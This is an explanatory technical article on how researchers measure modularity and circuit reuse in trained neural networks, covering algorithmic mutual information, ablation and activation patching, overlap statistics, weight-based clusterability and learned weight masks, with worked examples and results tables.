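# Modularity and Circuit Reuse Across Tasks in Trained Neural Networks

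## What modularity and reuse mean in a neural network, and why they are measured

A module in a neural network is a part that does an identifiable job and can be separated from the rest. Reuse means that the same part does the same job in more than one task. A network that adds numbers, translates French and answers questions about chemistry might have separate parts for each task, one set of parts for all three, or, more likely, some mixture. Training produces this arrangement without anyone deciding it in advance, so researchers have to take measurements inside the trained network to learn what it is.

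### Inside a trained network

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its smallest unit is the neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and applies a simple nonlinear function f to the total, giving the output f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The weights start out random. Training repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After training, the weights are fixed, and whatever the network learned about any of its tasks is somewhere in them.

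A recurrent network also has a memory, a list of numbers called the hidden state. At every time step, it computes a new hidden state from the old one and the next input, always using the same weights.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, for each token position, carries a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, through its layers. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, treat the stream as a shared channel that every component reads from and adds its output to. The components are attention heads, which copy information from some positions in the text to others, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Each layer has one MLP block, which contains thousands of neurons. Because all components add their outputs to the same stream, any component can influence any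 later one, even many layers further on.

So "part" can mean several things. The models in Li and Subramani's main comparison have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Two tasks may use the same blocks but different neurons inside them, so a finding about one kind of part may not hold for the other.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

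Researchers measure modularity and reuse because they want to know whether a system that does many tasks well must contain a common procedure that all of them use. Good behaviour alone doesn't show that it does. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, a write-up from a 2024 AI Safety Camp team, points out that a giant look-up table with a row for every possible history of observations could act as well as any planner. But such a table grows exponentially with time, and some theorists expect that pressure towards short descriptions would push a network into one search procedure for all its tasks.

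Evidence on this question tends to run together four claims about a pair of tasks:

1. The tasks share information: describing them jointly takes less room than describing them separately.
2. They depend on the same components.
3. Those components do the same job in both.
4. The shared part can be separated from the rest of the network.

None of these follows from the one before it. Much of the disagreement about modularity comes from measuring one and concluding another.

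### Shared information

The first claim has an exact form. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, and K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both x and y. The algorithmic mutual information of the two objects is the number of bits saved by the joint description:

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)

The equation holds up to small terms, which grow no faster than the logarithm of the objects' length.

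Suppose the shortest program for each of two tasks takes 600 bits, and the shortest program for both together takes 800. Then the tasks share 600 + 600 − 800 = 400 bits. Someone who already has the first program needs only about 200 more bits to specify the second.

The 400 shared bits could be a subroutine that both programs call, with another 200 bits of code specific to each. They could also be a table of facts that both programs contain, with no procedure in common. Also, K measures the length of the shortest possible description, and a trained network is probably longer than that. It could hold two copies of the same routine, each intertwined with the code around it, and the mutual information of the tasks would still be 400 bits.

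A worse problem is that the shared bits may not form an object of any kind. *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (Shen, 2011) illustrates this with two constructions. In the first, two 600-bit pieces are cut from a long random string so that they overlap in 300 bits. Each piece has complexity 600, the pair has complexity 900, and the 300 bits of mutual information are the overlap, which is itself a string. The second construction uses a random straight line in a plane whose coordinates come from a finite number system with 2³⁰⁰ elements. The line takes 600 bits to describe, 300 for its slope and 300 for its intercept. A random point on the line also takes 600, for its two coordinates. Given the line, only one coordinate is needed to find the point, so the pair takes 900. These are the same complexities as for the overlapping strings, so the mutual information is again 300 bits.

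Yet no 300-bit string can be read off from the point alone and also from the line alone. Shen cites an inequality showing that if computing a string takes at most e extra bits from the point, and at most e from the line, the string's own complexity is at most roughly 4e. Any string that is easy to compute from either object therefore contains almost no information. Peter Gács and János Körner found the first examples of this kind. *Common information revisited* (Razenshteyn, 2011) describes their result as a gap between mutual information and common information, where common information is a third message that can easily be extracted from either object. *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory* (Romashchenko and Zimand, 2017) makes the general point that the three complexities do not determine whether the gap exists. The figures 600, 600 and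 800 therefore don't determine whether the two tasks have a callable subroutine in common.

No algorithm computes K for arbitrary objects, so researchers cannot determine the mutual information of two real tasks from a network. They can instead interfere with the network's components.

### Dependence on the same components

Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting its output to zero or to its average, to see what fails. If zeroing one attention head cuts a model's accuracy at addition from 90% to 40% but doesn't worsen its translations, the head matters for addition and, on this evidence, not for translation.

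Activation patching swaps activity instead of deleting it. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies a component's activity from one run into the other and measures how much the answer changes. For example, the experimenter can insert a neuron's activity from "86 + 16" into a run on "86 + 15" and check whether 102 becomes more likely relative to 101. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used pairs of this sort in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. Testing many thousands of neurons in separate runs would take too much computation, so they estimated all the effects at once by multiplying each neuron's change in activity by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the answer is to that neuron.

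With either method, a set of components that together account for a behaviour is a circuit. Building a circuit by patching one component at a time can miss interactions between components, though. If head A feeds head B, patching A lets B recompute in response, and patching B leaves A at its normal value, so the experimenter never sees A changed and B set independently. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, worked out which mechanisms these patches cannot detect. If a and b are the two heads' outputs, a₀ is A's normal value, and B responds to A linearly, with b = ma + c, then the real mechanism could contain the term (a − a₀)(b − ma − c), which is zero in every state that single patches reach. If the candidate mechanisms are polynomials of degree three or less, the undetectable ones take up 30% of the dimensions for two components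 and 71.4% for five.

That result concerns idealised connections, and it may matter less in practice. When Kadu and colleagues changed both heads together in a well-known circuit of GPT-2 small, an early language model, the downstream head's effect moved by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. This is only one circuit, but measurements made on one head at a time still held there when both heads were changed.

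### The same job, and separability

Overlap means that two tasks depend on the same component, and reuse is a stronger claim. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so, as Li and Subramani observe, two tasks can rely on different features inside one head or block and share that component without using it for the same thing. A component can also do the same generic job in both tasks. Some MLP blocks plausibly turn tokens into a usable form for everything downstream, so two tasks could both fail without such a block even if they use different algorithms.

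Tasks can also be represented with similar structure while relying on mostly different neurons. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) examined a Qwen language model on tasks with a cyclic order, such as months, weekdays, musical notes and clock positions. The model represented each task's items in a circle. The neurons that mattered to each task were mostly different, but transplanting activity from a matched task still helped repair another task more than control transplants did.

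Neuroscientists have long tested separability by double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs function A but spares function B, and damage to a second region does the reverse. The result depends on what counts as a region. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) compared two tasks that have no computational requirement in common, using recurrent networks with a smooth nonlinearity. The index of double dissociation was 0.00 when the parts were single neurons, and 0.47 when a linear transformation of the activity made each part a weighted mixture of many neurons. A network can therefore fail the test at the level of neurons and pass it at the level of such mixtures, so a claim that a network "is not modular" is incomplete unless it specifies the parts. The test for a procedure shared across tasks would be harder to pass: removing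 the procedure should impair every task that uses it and spare abilities that do not.

### Measuring overlap, and what to compare it with

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union, which is the number of components two sets share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. If two tasks need ten heads each and share five, the index is 5/15, or about 0.33. The index ranges from 0 for disjoint sets to 1 for identical sets.

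Differences in set size lower the index, so a set of ten heads that lies wholly inside a set of forty scores only 0.25. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, therefore also report the intersection divided by the size of the smaller set, which is 1 for this example. Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, found less overlap between the weights for mathematics in English and Hindi than between those for German and Hindi, and one of their two explanations is simply that the English set was larger.

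A Jaccard index of 0.2 or 0.5 has to be compared with chance, because randomly chosen sets overlap too. *Overlapping Probabilities of Top Ranking Gene Lists*, a statistical paper from genetics, shows that two lists of n₁ items drawn at random from the same n items share n₁²/n items on average. In a model with 1,000 components, two random circuits of 100 components each would therefore share 10 on average, for an index of about 0.05. Two random circuits of 300 components each would share 90, for an index of about 0.18. The median index in the study of cyclic tasks was 0.122. Random sets would reach that figure if each contained about 22% of the available neurons, but would fall far short of it if each contained 1%.

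Tied scores can also inflate the measured overlap between circuits. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared circuits from differently trained versions of one model, taking the ten top-scoring attention heads from each. The overlap was high, but it fell sharply when they broke ties at random, so much of the agreement had come from a fixed tie-breaking rule.

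Unrelated tasks are a better baseline for overlap than random sets of neurons. Han and colleagues took the 0.1% of MLP neurons that mattered most to each of 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks from the same domain and 3.0% between tasks from different domains. Two random sets of the same size as these would share around 0.1% of their neurons. If chance were the only baseline, even grammar and arithmetic would count as sharing machinery, so the informative result is the fourfold difference between related and unrelated pairs.

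Ablation experiments also need a control, since removing any sizeable piece of a network does some harm. Li and Subramani compare each ablated circuit with a random set from outside it that has the same number of heads and of MLP blocks. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), a study of what models do when a prompt contradicts what they have memorised, drew ten random sets of five heads from the same upper layers as the heads it had selected. Ablating the random sets changed the behavioural score by −0.03 to +0.02 on average, while ablating the heads selected for following the prompt changed it by −0.31 to −0.83.

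## Finding groups of neurons from their connection weights

The most direct place to look for modules is in the weights. If a network consisted of two separate subnetworks, one for each task, the weights connecting them would be close to zero, and a researcher could find the division without running the network. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to measure how well a network's neurons divide into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups, a property called clusterability.

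### Turning a network into a graph and cutting it

The method first reduces the network to a graph that shows only which neurons connect and how strongly. Each neuron, including the input pixels and outputs, becomes a node, and each weight between neurons in adjacent layers becomes an edge. The strength of an edge is the absolute value of its weight, so −3 and 3 count the same.

Now divide the points into k groups. For a group X, let W(X, rest) be the total strength of the edges that leave the group. Let vol(X), the group's volume, be the total edge strength attached to each of its neurons, added up over the neurons. An edge inside the group counts twice in the volume, once at each end. The normalized cut, or n-cut, is the sum over groups:

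n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest)/vol(Xₖ)

A low value means that most connection strength stays inside the groups. Dividing by the volume ensures that splitting off one weakly connected neuron doesn't produce a low value. All of a lone neuron's edges leave its group, so its term is 1, the maximum.

An example network has two inputs, a and b, and two hidden neurons, c and d. Input a connects to c with weight 3 and to d with weight 1, while b connects to c with weight 1 and to d with weight 3. Each neuron has a total edge strength of 4, so the group {a,c} has volume 8. Two edges leave it, a–d and b–c, with a combined strength of 2. The group {b,d} has the same volume and the same edges leaving it, so the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. Other divisions have higher n-cuts. Pairing a with d and b with c gives 1.5, and splitting off a alone gives 1.33.

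If we rearrange the same four weights as [[3,3],[1,1]], a has a total strength of 6, b has 2, and c and d have 4 each. The best division is still {a,c} and {b,d}, but the volumes are 10 and 6 and the crossing edges have a total strength of 4, so the n-cut is 4/10 + 4/6, or about 1.07.

Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups, k, gives the probability that an edge leads out of a group, if the group is picked at random and then one of the edge ends attached to it is picked with probability proportional to the edge's weight. This probability is 25% for the first arrangement and 53% for the second. Filan and colleagues used 12 groups, so their scores can run from 0 to 12, and a random division into 12 equal groups would score about 11.

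A network with a thousand neurons has far too many possible divisions to check, so they used spectral clustering, which finds a good division approximately:

1. Put the edge strengths in a matrix A, and each neuron's total edge strength on the diagonal of a matrix D.
2. Compute the normalized Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A).
3. Find its k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron, and a small eigenvalue means that strongly connected neurons receive similar numbers.
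4. Treat each neuron's k numbers as coordinates, and group nearby points with a standard algorithm, k-means.

For the weights [[3,1],[1,3]], the first eigenvector gives all four neurons the same number. The second gives +1 to a and c and −1 to b and d, and grouping the neurons by sign produces the best division.

### Absolute and relative clusterability

Filan and colleagues call a network with a low n-cut absolutely clusterable. A low n-cut alone is weak evidence of organisation, because uneven weights lower it however they are arranged. If most weights in a layer are near zero and a few are large, even a random arrangement will contain some fairly isolated groups.

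As a control, they made 50 copies of each trained network, shuffled the weights within each layer of each copy, and ran the clustering again. A network is relatively clusterable if its n-cut is low compared with those of its shuffled copies, and one whose n-cut is below all 50 has a p-value of just under 0.02. The four-neuron example would fail this test because two of the six distinct arrangements of its weights give an n-cut of 0.5, so a shuffled copy would tie with the original a third of the time.

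The two measures can give opposite results. L₁ regularization, a training penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, pushes many weights towards zero. Five networks trained with it on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, had a mean n-cut of 9.06, compared with 10.2 to 10.4 for untrained networks and a mean of 6.50 for the shuffled copies. The trained networks were therefore more clusterable than before training, but much less clusterable than the same weights in random order.

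### How clusterable trained networks are

The fully connected networks in the study had four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Some were pruned, meaning that a second phase of training gradually removed 90% of the weights. Some used dropout, which sets randomly chosen neurons to zero during training.

Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image. In the graphs of these networks, each point was a channel, which is the set of neurons that apply one filter at every position. The small networks had three convolutional layers. The larger ones were a version of VGG, a deep image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each row below is an average over five networks.

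| Network | N-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, pruned, dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
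| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruned, dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

The fully connected networks were reliably more clusterable than chance, and dropout widened the gap. The convolutional results were much less consistent. Small convolutional networks were consistently more clusterable than chance only with L₂ regularization, a penalty on squared weights, and pruning then removed the effect. VGGs trained without dropout were far less clusterable than the same networks with their weights randomly shuffled.

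Filan and colleagues also tested six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, comparing each with 100 shuffled copies. All six had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of their copies. The margins were mostly small: 7.80 against 8.21 for VGG-16, 4.13 against 4.19 for ResNet-50 and 2.91 against 2.94 for Inception-V3. Inception-V3 and its shuffled copies both have low n-cuts because its designers built it out of parallel branches, and shuffling leaves that architecture intact. Nearly all of its clusterability therefore comes from its design rather than from what it learned.

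The effect is modest even where it is statistically solid. In the pruned fully connected networks with dropout, about 70% (8.35/12) of the connection strength attached to a typical group leads out of it, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies and about 86% in untrained networks. The study's earlier version, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense", and that seems to fit the later numbers too.

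The 2020 results were also more mixed. With 4 groups and 320 shuffled copies of each network, 7 of the 10 pruned MNIST networks had a lower n-cut than every copy. All 10 networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, did too, but only 1 of 10 trained on CIFAR-10 did. Five of the CIFAR-10 networks were less clusterable than all 320 of their copies. Dropout raised the MNIST count to 10 and the CIFAR-10 count to 9, while the Fashion-MNIST count stayed at 10.

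These results depend partly on the number of groups. With 7 or 10 groups, all the MNIST networks passed even without dropout, though still only 1 or 2 in 10 CIFAR-10 networks did. With 2 groups, Filan and colleagues found that no MNIST or Fashion-MNIST network passed, so whatever structure these networks have is not a division into two halves.

### Independent subtasks and separate datasets

Clusters may form because different parts of a network compute different things and require little information from each other. Filan and colleagues tested this explanation with "halves" datasets, in which two images, each squeezed to half its width, sit side by side. In the "diff" version, the two digits are random and the correct answer is the last digit of their sum, so 7 and 5 give 2. A network could use some neurons for the left digit and others for the right, then combine the results near the end.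 In the "same" version, both halves show the same digit and that digit is the answer, so the task has no separate subtasks.

Pruned MNIST networks trained on the "diff" version had an n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffled copies. Those trained on the "same" version had 8.92 against 9.04. The gap was therefore about six times as large when the task had independent parts. For pruned networks trained on clothing images, the gaps were much closer, at 0.41 for "diff" and 0.35 for "same", and the "diff" networks were slightly less clusterable in absolute terms. An equivalent test used small convolutional networks, with the two images in separate colour channels. None of the 20 pruned networks in that test was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies. Only 4 of the 20 unpruned networks were, all trained on the "diff" version.

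The halves task is one task with two parts, but another experiment came closer to training a network on two tasks. Filan and colleagues mixed MNIST with a dataset called LINES, whose images contain vertical lines and whose labels give the number of lines. They reasoned that if separate regions handled the two kinds of image, the mixture should produce a lower n-cut than either dataset alone. In pruned networks without dropout, the mixture's n-cut was 7.96, which fell between 7.36 for LINES and 8.88 for MNIST. When each dataset had its own five answer classes, which ought to make separation easier, the mixture's n-cut rose to 8.26. LINES is artificial and the test is indirect, but the results give no sign that the networks developed separate regions for the two kinds of image.

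In another task, a network received two numbers, x and y, and had to output 512 polynomials at once, each a sum of some of the nine terms 1, x, y, xy, x² and so on up to x²y². Every term other than the constant appears in 256 of the polynomials, so an efficient network would compute each term once and reuse it. The pruned networks had an n-cut of 8.01, compared with 9.30 for their shuffled copies, one of the larger gaps in the study. This might be because separate groups of neurons compute the shared terms, but a low n-cut does not show what any group computes.

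Clusters may also form without meaningful subtasks. Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing and were no more clusterable than untrained ones, so the training procedure alone doesn't create clusters. With 3,000 images and more training, all ten networks without dropout memorised the labels. After pruning, their mean n-cut was 8.75, against 9.15 for their shuffled copies, and each network had a lower n-cut than all its copies. They were about as clusterable as the networks that had learned to read digits. Random labels have no subtasks, so this much relative clusterability can come from memorisation.

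### Whether the groups have functions

Ablation can test whether a group has a particular function. The 2020 study divided the neurons of one Fashion-MNIST network into 10 groups and disabled the part of each group that lay in a single layer. A part counted as important if it held at least 5% of the layer's neurons, disabling it lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and this drop was larger than the drop from disabling any of 100 random sets of the same size. Some parts met these criteria, but many were too small or made little difference to accuracy.

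Disabling two parts together gave hints about how they were connected. Suppose X is in an earlier layer than Y, and each matters on its own. If X stops mattering once Y is disabled, everything useful that X computes probably passes through Y. By this reasoning, a group's parts in earlier layers appeared to feed into its parts in later layers.

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, extended these tests to several image classifiers. They compared each group within a layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer, measuring importance, which is the accuracy lost when the group is removed, and coherence, which is the degree to which its neurons respond to the same thing. One test of coherence searched for a single image that excites the whole group, on the reasoning that related neurons should be easier to excite together.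 Another checked whether removing the group reduced accuracy much more for some classes than for others.

To summarise a network, they ranked each group among its random counterparts and combined the ranks into a Fisher statistic, which is about 0.98 if the groups are no different from random ones and rises when unusually many rank near the top. The statistic for importance exceeded 0.98 in every network they tested, reaching 2.54 for VGG-16 on ImageNet. In the CIFAR-10 VGG it was 1.50, but the average importance of weight-based groups was only 0.68, on a scale where 1 means equal to random groups. Clustering had found a few very important groups among many that were less important than random ones.

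The coherence results are more relevant to reuse. The groups tended to respond to common features of the images, but they were specific to a class in almost no condition. In VGG-16 they were less class-specific than random groups. If recognising each class counts as a small task, these groups look more like feature detectors shared by many classes than separate machinery for each class. However, all the classes belong to one classification problem, and no study in this line of work compared a group's function in two different tasks.

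Networks trained to add two side-by-side digits gave the clearest match between groups and functions. Almost all the groups in their first layer responded mainly to one half of the image, much more so than random groups did.

Clustering by weights might just collect redundant neurons, near-copies that would naturally respond alike. Hod and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. First, clustering neurons by correlated activity should be better at finding copies, yet its groups were not reliably more important or coherent. Second, VGGs trained without dropout or L₂ regularization should contain fewer copies, yet they still had important groups. Redundancy is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though some groups could still be collections of copies.

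A network's connections can be modular without its functions being modular, and the reverse is also possible. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) examined networks made of sub-networks with adjustable connections between them. Three measures of functional specialization all rose as these connections became sparser. But a network could have moderately high structural modularity and almost no functional modularity, and only extremely sparse connections guaranteed specialization.

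Clustering can also make the reverse error and miss modules that exist. Suppose a network has inputs x₁ and x₂, hidden neurons h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and outputs (h₁ + h₂)/2 and (h₁ − h₂)/2. The outputs equal x₁ and x₂, so the network does two independent jobs. Yet each input connects to both hidden neurons with the same absolute weight, and both hidden neurons connect equally to each output, so nothing in the graph distinguishes the two jobs. The modules are the mixtures h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂, which no grouping of individual neurons can separate. As with the recurrent networks that Saha and colleagues tested, modules may not show up in single neurons, so a high n-cut doesn't show that a network lacks them. Finding them takes data from the tasks, which researchers use either to cluster units by their activity or to learn weight masks, which select the weights to keep for one task.

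### Training networks to form clusters

Clusters might be worth producing on purpose if they made networks easier to analyze in parts. One of two methods Filan and colleagues tried adds a penalty during training on the Laplacian's second, third and fourth eigenvalues, because a network with lower eigenvalues is easier to divide. For example, the second eigenvalue is 0.5 for the weights [[3,1],[1,3]] and 1 for [[3,3],[1,1]]. In small pruned networks, the penalty reduced the n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, but it also reduced test accuracy from 93.4% to 89.6%.

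The other method changes the weights only once, before training. It gives each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, multiplies the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, and then trains as usual. Pruned MNIST networks that started this way ended with an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 9.20 for shuffled copies, and lost no accuracy. The tags are arbitrary, so the final clusters depend heavily on the initial weights. The method had a much smaller effect on convolutional networks.

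In an ordinary fully connected network, swapping two neurons in a layer along with their weights changes neither the error nor the usual penalties, so training does not favour placing related neurons close together. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) uses a brain-inspired method that penalises long connections, which makes the neurons' positions matter. On many simple tasks, this produced modules visible in a drawing of the network. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applied the same kind of penalty to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to act from rewards, and added methods for extracting the modules and working out what they do.

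Clusters made in this way may not specialise. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, in both language models and image classifiers. The paper's measure, C, is the share of a layer's squared weights that lies inside clusters, and chance is 1/k for k clusters. For the weights [[3,1],[1,3]], with the 3s inside clusters, C is (9 + 9)/20 = 0.9. An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.6 with two clusters, where chance is 0.5, and Pythia-70m, a small language model, gave similar results.

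They then added a reward for high C to the training objective. They assigned neurons arbitrarily to four equal clusters, and training concentrated the weights within those clusters. To look for specialization, they switched off one cluster at a time, and then all clusters but one. In a CIFAR-10 network trained with the reward, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, but clusters in a network trained without the reward also specialized by class. In Gemma, a Google language model that they trained on chemistry problems, they found hardly any specialization by category of problem, with or without the reward. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a single cluster usually could not handle an example, with or without the reward.

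Training for clusterability did shrink the circuits. When Golechha and colleagues pruned each network to the part it needed for a given CIFAR-10 class, the ordinary network needed 61% more parameters on average than the clustered one. They also trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo a fixed number, and it solved the task completely with every component fully clusterable. Its internal representation of the numbers closely resembled the one other researchers had found in an ordinary transformer, which suggests that both use the same algorithm. If so, clusterability depends on how a network lays out a computation, and two networks with very different n-cuts could be running the same algorithm.

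A related approach limits the number of connections without grouping neurons into clusters. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* compared a language model trained with few non-zero weights with an ordinary one that predicted text equally well. For each task in a set, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could reach a given level of performance. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller, which makes them easier to read. However, a replication on LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results on tasks such as matching a pronoun to a name, but also gave four lines of evidence that the pruning method finds circuits that misrepresent how the model works.

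## Finding the weights that each task needs

Clustering uses only connection strengths, so it doesn't show which task a group of neurons serves. Csordás and colleagues instead freeze a trained network, pick a task it can already do, and learn a weight mask that keeps a small set of weights sufficient for the task and removes the rest. Comparing the masks for two tasks shows which weights both need.

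The method identifies weights rather than neurons because a neuron can simply pass values along. Two tasks may pass values through the same neuron but compute them with different weights, and comparing neurons would count this as sharing.

### Learning a mask

A network with a million weights has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible masks, so the search has to use the same gradual adjustment that trains networks. Each weight wᵢ gets an adjustable number lᵢ, and the probability of keeping the weight is σ(lᵢ) = 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)). All these probabilities start at 0.9, where lᵢ is about 2.2. At every training step, the method draws two random numbers between 0 and 1, U₁ and U₂, and computes

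sᵢ = σ((lᵢ − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

This is the Gumbel-sigmoid. The weight stays for that step if sᵢ is above 0.5. With lᵢ at 2.2, draws of 0.3 and 0.6 give an sᵢ of 0.79, so the weight stays, while draws of 0.05 and 0.9 give 0.24, so it is removed. The weight stays with probability σ(lᵢ) regardless of the temperature τ, which Csordás and colleagues set to 1.

A yes-or-no decision gives training nothing to work with, because a tiny change in lᵢ almost never flips it. The straight-through estimator gets around this:

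bᵢ = [1(sᵢ > 0.5) − sᵢ]stop + sᵢ

Here 1(sᵢ > 0.5) is 1 if the weight stays and 0 otherwise, and "stop" means that training treats the bracketed term as a constant. So bᵢ is exactly 0 or 1, but it has the gradient of the smooth quantity sᵢ. The masked network uses wᵢbᵢ in place of wᵢ. Fractional masks would be easier to train, but they could rescale the weights and so change what the network computes.

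Training minimises the error on the chosen task plus a penalty, α(l₁ + l₂ + …), which lowers each weight's keep probability unless the task needs that weight. After training, the mask keeps the weights with σ(lᵢ) > 0.5. If α is too low, the mask retains useless weights, and tasks appear to share more weights than they do. If α is too high, the mask removes weights that the task needs. Csordás and colleagues raise α until a mask for the network's full task starts to lose accuracy, then lower it slightly.

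To compare the masks for two tasks, A and B, they report the Jaccard index and the overlap relative to the smaller mask. But nobody knows how much sharing to expect between two real tasks, so they rely more on a test with inverted masks. They remove all the weights that task A's mask keeps and test the network on both tasks. If it fails at A but can still do B, then B doesn't need the removed weights.

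### Two operations, and one operation twice

The experiments test for specialization, where a network uses different weights for different functions, and reuse, where it uses the same weights every time it performs the same function.

To test specialization, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two two-digit numbers and output the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output neurons, which should encourage sharing. The two masks shared many weights in the first and last layers, but fewer in the hidden layers. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so the Jaccard index could be at most about 0.26, even if multiplication used every addition weight. A feedforward network (one without memory) that kept only its addition weights added the numbers when asked to multiply them.

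To test reuse, they trained networks to compute a + b and c + d from four input numbers. Each pair had its own input and output neurons. A single adder could serve both pairs if the early layers passed them to it in the same form. Since a feedforward network can't use the same weights for two sums at once, it received one pair at a time, with the other set to zero. They also tested LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what the memory keeps. The LSTMs received the pairs either together or one after the other.

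All these networks scored 100% or very close to it before any weights were removed. The table shows their accuracy on both tasks after the inverted-mask test, averaged over ten runs.

| Tasks | Network | Without the first task's weights | Without the second task's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition; multiplication | Feedforward | 13%; 69% | 20%; 17% |
| Addition; multiplication | LSTM | 2%; 6% | 1%; 2% |
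| a + b; c + d | Feedforward | 20%; 94% | 92%; 21% |
| a + b; c + d | LSTM, pairs together | 2%; 100% | 99%; 2% |
| a + b; c + d | LSTM, pairs in turn | 4%; 96% | 99%; 3% |

The networks learned addition twice, in two separate copies. These copies shared fewer weights with each other than two different operations did, whereas an efficient designer would reuse more weights for the same operation. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

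To test whether the method could detect sharing, the researchers took a trained feedforward network and copied the first pair's input and output weights to the second pair, so that the hidden layers could not distinguish the pairs. The masks then overlapped almost completely in the hidden layers.

Redundancy is a more serious complication. In a further test, they removed one pair's weights from the hidden layers only, leaving the first and last layers intact. The network was still around 90% accurate on both sums, including the one whose hidden-layer weights had been removed. The hidden layers evidently contain several subnetworks that can add, and a mask identifies one that is sufficient. Masks that don't overlap therefore show that the network can compute the two sums with separate weights, but the intact network might still use some of the same weights for both.

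The researchers also looked for reuse between tasks learned one after another. They trained one network on 11 versions of the MNIST digits, each with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed order. A new first layer could undo each scrambling, so all the later layers could in principle stay the same. They reset the first layer for every version, froze the other weights that earlier versions used, and trained weights and masks together. Less than 20% of the weights were shared until a layer ran out of free ones. The later layers shared much more when the masks were initialized to strongly favor old weights, which suggests that a shared solution was available but training did not reach it without that initialization.

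Their explanation is that standard networks are bad at routing. To send c and d through the adder that handles a and b, a network has to move the numbers without changing how it represents them. But it can only move numbers by multiplying them by weights, which usually changes the representation too, so learning a second adder may be easier.

### Commands, equations and photographs

If a network has learned general rules, the weights it needs for some examples of a rule should also handle other examples. Researchers can test this with SCAN, a dataset in which a network has to translate artificial commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". In one version, the training examples contain "jump" only on its own, and the test examples combine it with other words.

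Csordás and colleagues first trained an LSTM and a small transformer on commands of every kind, so both networks could handle the combinations. They then trained masks on examples that left out some combinations, and accuracy fell sharply when they tested the masked networks on those combinations. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the word JUMP. They infer that the network had learned patterns for when to output JUMP, rather than a general rule for "twice" that applies to any action.

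They repeated the test with five kinds of problem from the Mathematics Dataset, a collection of school-level questions written as text. These included sorting, differentiation and linear equations. Each kind had its own transformer. Masks trained on easy problems did consistently worse on hard problems than masks trained on all difficulties, although the same rules apply to easy and hard problems.

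These results have another possible reading, because the penalty favors the smallest subnetwork that handles the restricted examples, which need not be the mechanism the full network uses on them. If "jump" appears only alone there, a mask can delete a general rule for combinations involving it without hurting performance on the restricted examples. On SCAN, the masked networks still did much better than networks trained only on the restricted examples, so the masks kept some of what the full networks had learned about combinations.

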